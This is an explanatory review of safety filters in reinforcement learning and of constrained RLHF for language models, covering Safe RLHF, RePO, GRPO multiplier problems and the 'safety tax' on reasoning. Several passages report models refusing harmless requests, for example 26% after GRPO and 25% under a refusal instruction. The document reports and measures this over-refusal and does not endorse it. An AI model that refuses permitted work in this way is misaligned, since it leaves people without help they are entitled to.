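Learning curves usually omit the work of building the filter. Oh and colleagues trained their fallback policy for 2 million steps, 20 times the training budget on Goal. Even if a filter saved the entire 150,000-step Circle budget on every task, it would take 14 tasks to save more steps than that training used. Such reuse is possible because the same filter works for any task with the same dynamics and failures. The rollout filter also simulates up to 100 steps for every real one, or up to 15 million over a run on Circle. For the value filter, Oh and colleagues tried several safety thresholds and kept the one with the best combination of return and violations.

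The zero violations likewise cover only the training of the task policy, and exclude any violations while the fallback policy learned by trial and error in a simulator. Training the fallback policy this way can still be very worthwhile for a physical robot, because a simulated crash does no physical damage and a real one may destroy the machine. It is a poor choice if the task itself runs only in simulation and the aim is to save computing time.

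Other filters need less computation but more prior knowledge. Alshiekh and colleagues computed each of their grid-world shields in at most two seconds, from an exact model of the grid. Jansen and colleagues needed about ten minutes for the smallest Pac-Man maze and five and a half hours for the largest on a single processor core, after learning how the ghosts move. Pranger and Könighofer generate the model automatically, but only for grid worlds, and their software has to list every state, which limits it to small problems. Carr and colleagues need to know every transition that can occur, but not its probability. If the shield only has to avoid bad states, it remains safe when the list of transitions includes some that never happen, but not when the list omits one that does.

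Alshiekh and colleagues argue that when an action's safety depends on the state, some model of which actions are unsafe is unavoidable. The unfiltered agents in these comparisons usually had no such model. To separate the effect of filtering from that of the extra knowledge, an experimenter could let the unfiltered agent practise in the same model before counting its training steps.

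## Safety constraints in the training of language models

A safety filter needs a reliable test of which actions are unsafe, and such a test is hard to build for a language model. Each action adds one token (a word or part of a word), but harm usually depends on the whole answer and the request. Developers who want to constrain a language model therefore usually train it against a learned score for harm.

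### One score for help, another for harm

The standard starting point is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a separate neural network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

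A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) scores them separately. Crowdworkers ranked answers once for helpfulness and once for harm, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The researchers used the helpfulness rankings to train a reward model R(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the answer. They used the harm rankings and safety labels to train a cost model C(x, y), which should be positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

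They began with a hard constraint, C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every answer the model might give. Because this is difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they replaced it with a limit on the average:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where d adjusts how strict the limit is. A primal-dual loop enforces it by adjusting the multiplier λ.

Safe RLHF applied a safety constraint to Alpaca-7B, a small model that had learned only by imitating example answers. Training ran for three rounds, with prompts that had provoked harmful answers added from the second round on. On the paper's test prompts, the share of answers that human raters judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Helpfulness also rose by 364 points on the Elo scale, which rates models by pairwise comparisons. This doesn't show that the constraint had no effect on helpfulness, because Alpaca-7B had never been trained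 on human preferences before and might have improved more without the constraint.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved results on one goal but worsened them on the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

### Why the limit is seldom hard

When a safety constraint limits only the average cost of a model's answers, a harmless answer with a cost of −10 more than offsets a harmful one with a cost of 5. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In one of their experiments, a model already met the average limit even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe, and further training under that limit did not make it safer.

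Their method, RePO, penalises only the positive part of the cost, max(C, 0), so a very safe answer cannot offset a harmful one. They compared it with Safe RLHF on two models:

| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness score | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
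| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Both RePO models also met the average limit, with a lower average cost than their Safe RLHF counterparts. So on Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF could have gained at least 1.36 more points of helpfulness within its own limit, unless RePO gained them by moving further from the original model. Most of that shortfall probably comes from the training method, not the constraint.

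RePO did not achieve a hard constraint either, since 4% to 9% of its answers still had a positive cost. The cost model can also be wrong. In the three rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost models matched the crowdworkers' safety labels on 85% to 96% of test answers. GPT-4 judged far fewer answers safe than the cost model did, but mostly on different prompts, so the gap does not measure only the cost model's error.

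Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical guarantee. They train the model against a pessimistic estimate of its average cost, then test it on held-out prompts. The procedure returns the model if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit, and otherwise returns no solution. The probability of returning a model whose average cost exceeds the limit is at most a level the designer chooses, such as 10%.

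The guarantee covers errors from testing on a limited number of prompts. It does not cover mistakes by the cost model, and it assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. The extra caution did not visibly reduce helpfulness. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 rated the answers of a model trained this way more helpful than a Safe RLHF model's in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%.

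### When the multiplier has no effect

Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) shows that this division can cancel the multiplier.

On a harmful prompt, Han's reward is 1 − p, where p is the estimated probability that the answer gives harmful help. The constraint subtracts λp, which makes the total 1 − (1 + λ)p. Suppose two answers have p = 0.2 and p = 0.6. Their rewards are 0.8 and 0.4 when λ = 0, and 0 and −2 when λ = 4. Normalisation turns both pairs into +1 and −1, so raising λ has no effect.

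Han tested this on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that takes text and images. With a limit of 10% on harmful answers, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7. The model still answered 10.2% of adversarial test prompts harmfully, compared with 8.9% after training with no limit.

With several constraints, dividing by the standard deviation also distorts the trade-off between them, because raising one multiplier changes the standard deviation and therefore the weight of the reward and every other cost. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) instead normalises the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers. This kept models closer to their constraint limits, with equal or better task performance, in a gridworld, a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task.

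Han found a second problem, which separate normalisation does not solve. The model also had a 10% limit on refusing harmless requests, but the automatic scorer put the refusal rate at 18% when the labelled rate was 2%, a bias of 16 percentage points. If a multiplier settles, the measured rate equals the limit, so the true rate equals the limit minus the scorer's bias. Here that would be 10% − 16% = −6%, which is impossible. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising and discouraged refusals, while the other constraint encouraged them on harmful prompts.

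| Training, with the open scorer | Harmful answers to adversarial prompts |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no limits | 8.9% |
| Limits, separate normalisation, uncorrected scores | 7.6% |
| Limits, separate normalisation, corrected scores | 4.8% |

About 200 labelled answers for each question put to the scorer were enough to correct it. When Han instead distorted another scorer to underestimate harm, λ fell to zero and the limit had no effect, even though the scorer still ranked answers in the same order. These experiments are direct evidence that multiplier problems and biased estimates of harm affect language models.

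The corrected limits caused little measurable loss of ability. Accuracy on 300 general questions about images stayed between 78.0% and 80.7%, compared with 79.0% for the original model. Refusals of harmless requests that look risky rose from 1.3% under standard GRPO to 4.0%, but that test had only 100 prompts.

### Staying within the limit during training

All of these methods may produce models that break the limit before training ends. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the barrier method of Ni and Kamgarpour to prevent this. The learner makes small random changes to the policy's parameters and, instead of using a reward or cost model, asks people which of two answers is better and whether an answer is acceptable. It then takes a step small enough that, given the uncertainty in these judgments,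 the policy cannot break any limit.

They prove that, with high probability, every policy the learner runs meets every limit on average harm, including the slightly altered policies it runs only to gather feedback. Individual answers may still be harmful. The proof assumes that:

- the learner starts from a policy known to meet every limit with some margin
- small parameter changes have predictably small effects
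- near any limit, some change to the policy improves all the constraints that are close to being broken
- people's judgments follow a known formula based on the true scores, so their errors are random and not systematic.

Han's scorer shows why the last assumption matters. A consistent bias in the judgments could make an unsafe policy look safe.

To reach accuracy ε, the method needs on the order of 1/ε⁸ + n⁵/ε⁷ human judgments, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of trainable parameters. Doubling n multiplies the second term by 32. Chen and colleagues tested the method on a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, which they froze, training only eight added parameters with simulated judgments. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74, and no policy broke the limit. A primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies broke the limit. Its policies within the limit still averaged 2.86, so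 the guarantee came with some loss of helpfulness.

### The safety tax

Other research measures whether safety training makes models worse at unrelated tasks. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They took models that had finished their reasoning training and trained them for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. This was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples. Unlike constrained reinforcement learning, it involved no reward, limit or multiplier.

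They used two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long chains of thought. The results for s1.1-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, were:

| Model | AIME24 (maths) | GPQA (science) | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
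| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Fine-tuning on DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but halved the model's average accuracy on these tests, leaving it lower than before reasoning training. Training on the same short thought 1,000 times may have taught the model to stop reasoning. Fine-tuning on equally short answers to harmless questions would help test this, but Huang and colleagues report no such control.

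Their results for other models suggest that the loss is not simply a trade-off for safety. Training on SafeChain lowered LIMO32B's GPQA score from 49.5% to 41.4%, yet its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. DeepSeek32B lost only one point of accuracy, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. SafeChain's text came from a related DeepSeek model, so Huang and colleagues conjecture that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model would write anyway.

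Later work is consistent with this. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trains each model on safe reasoning it generated itself, and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adapts existing safety data to the model's own style of output. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that supervised safety training weakened reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning improved both safety and reasoning in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

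Reinforcement learning does not always avoid the loss, however. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, compared several methods on four models, including one of their own called Beacon. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, over four tests of reasoning:

| Model | DirectRefusal | GRPO | ThinkSafe | Beacon |
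|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +1.2 | +2.7 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.9 | +2.0 | +2.3 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | −1.5 | −1.7 | +0.4 | +1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | −4.7 | −4.4 | −0.1 | +0.3 |

For the model in the bottom row, GRPO cut harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 52% to 19%, and Beacon cut them to 21%. GRPO lowered reasoning accuracy by 4.4 points but Beacon did not lower it, so a reduction of this size did not require a loss of reasoning accuracy. The model also refused 26% of the harmless prompts in another test after GRPO, compared with 0.4% after Beacon.

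Beacon addresses a weakness in GRPO. If every sampled answer to a prompt is unsafe, they all receive the same reward, so the rewards provide no information about what a better answer would look like. When a model answers safely 1% of the time, a group of eight answers contains both safe and unsafe ones in only about 8% of cases. Beacon gives the model a safe reference answer to imitate on harmful prompts. On harmless prompts, it penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour.

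These results come from small and medium-sized models, and none of the methods in the table enforces an explicit limit. The results measure side effects of safety training, which a constrained method might or might not have.

### What a limit on harm takes away

In the grid examples, a constraint lowered value by removing actions that led to reward. The same explanation applies to harmful requests. A detailed answer to a request for help with a crime may score highly for helpfulness, but a limit on harm rules it out, and designers intend the resulting loss in helpfulness score.

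A limit on harm cannot explain a fall in maths scores, because it forbids no correct solution to an algebra problem. An agent that stored a separate policy for each prompt could refuse every harmful request and solve algebra as before. A language model uses the same parameters for both, so training on one kind of prompt can change its answers to the other. This explanation fits the results for LIMO32B, whose reasoning got worse without any gain in safety, and the better results from training data that resembles the model's own writing. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from before safety training to after it. That definition includes drops caused by these side effects, whether or not a safe model could have avoided them.

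A constraint can also make a model refuse harmless requests when the model cannot tell them from similar harmful ones. Han gave the untrained Qwen model a written instruction to decline harmful requests. This reduced harmful answers from 17.1% to 5.0%, about as low as training with corrected limits did, but the model refused 25% of the harmless requests that looked risky. The model trained with corrected limits refused 4% of them.

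There is less evidence that a strict limit makes language models need more data. In theory, the number of samples needed grows as the feasibility margin shrinks, but none of these studies varied the margin and counted the samples. Han's result with the tightest limit, 5%, is suggestive at most. After 80 training steps, the model still gave harmful answers to 6.5% of test prompts, and λ was still rising. That could be due to a shortage of data, a slow multiplier or a short training run.
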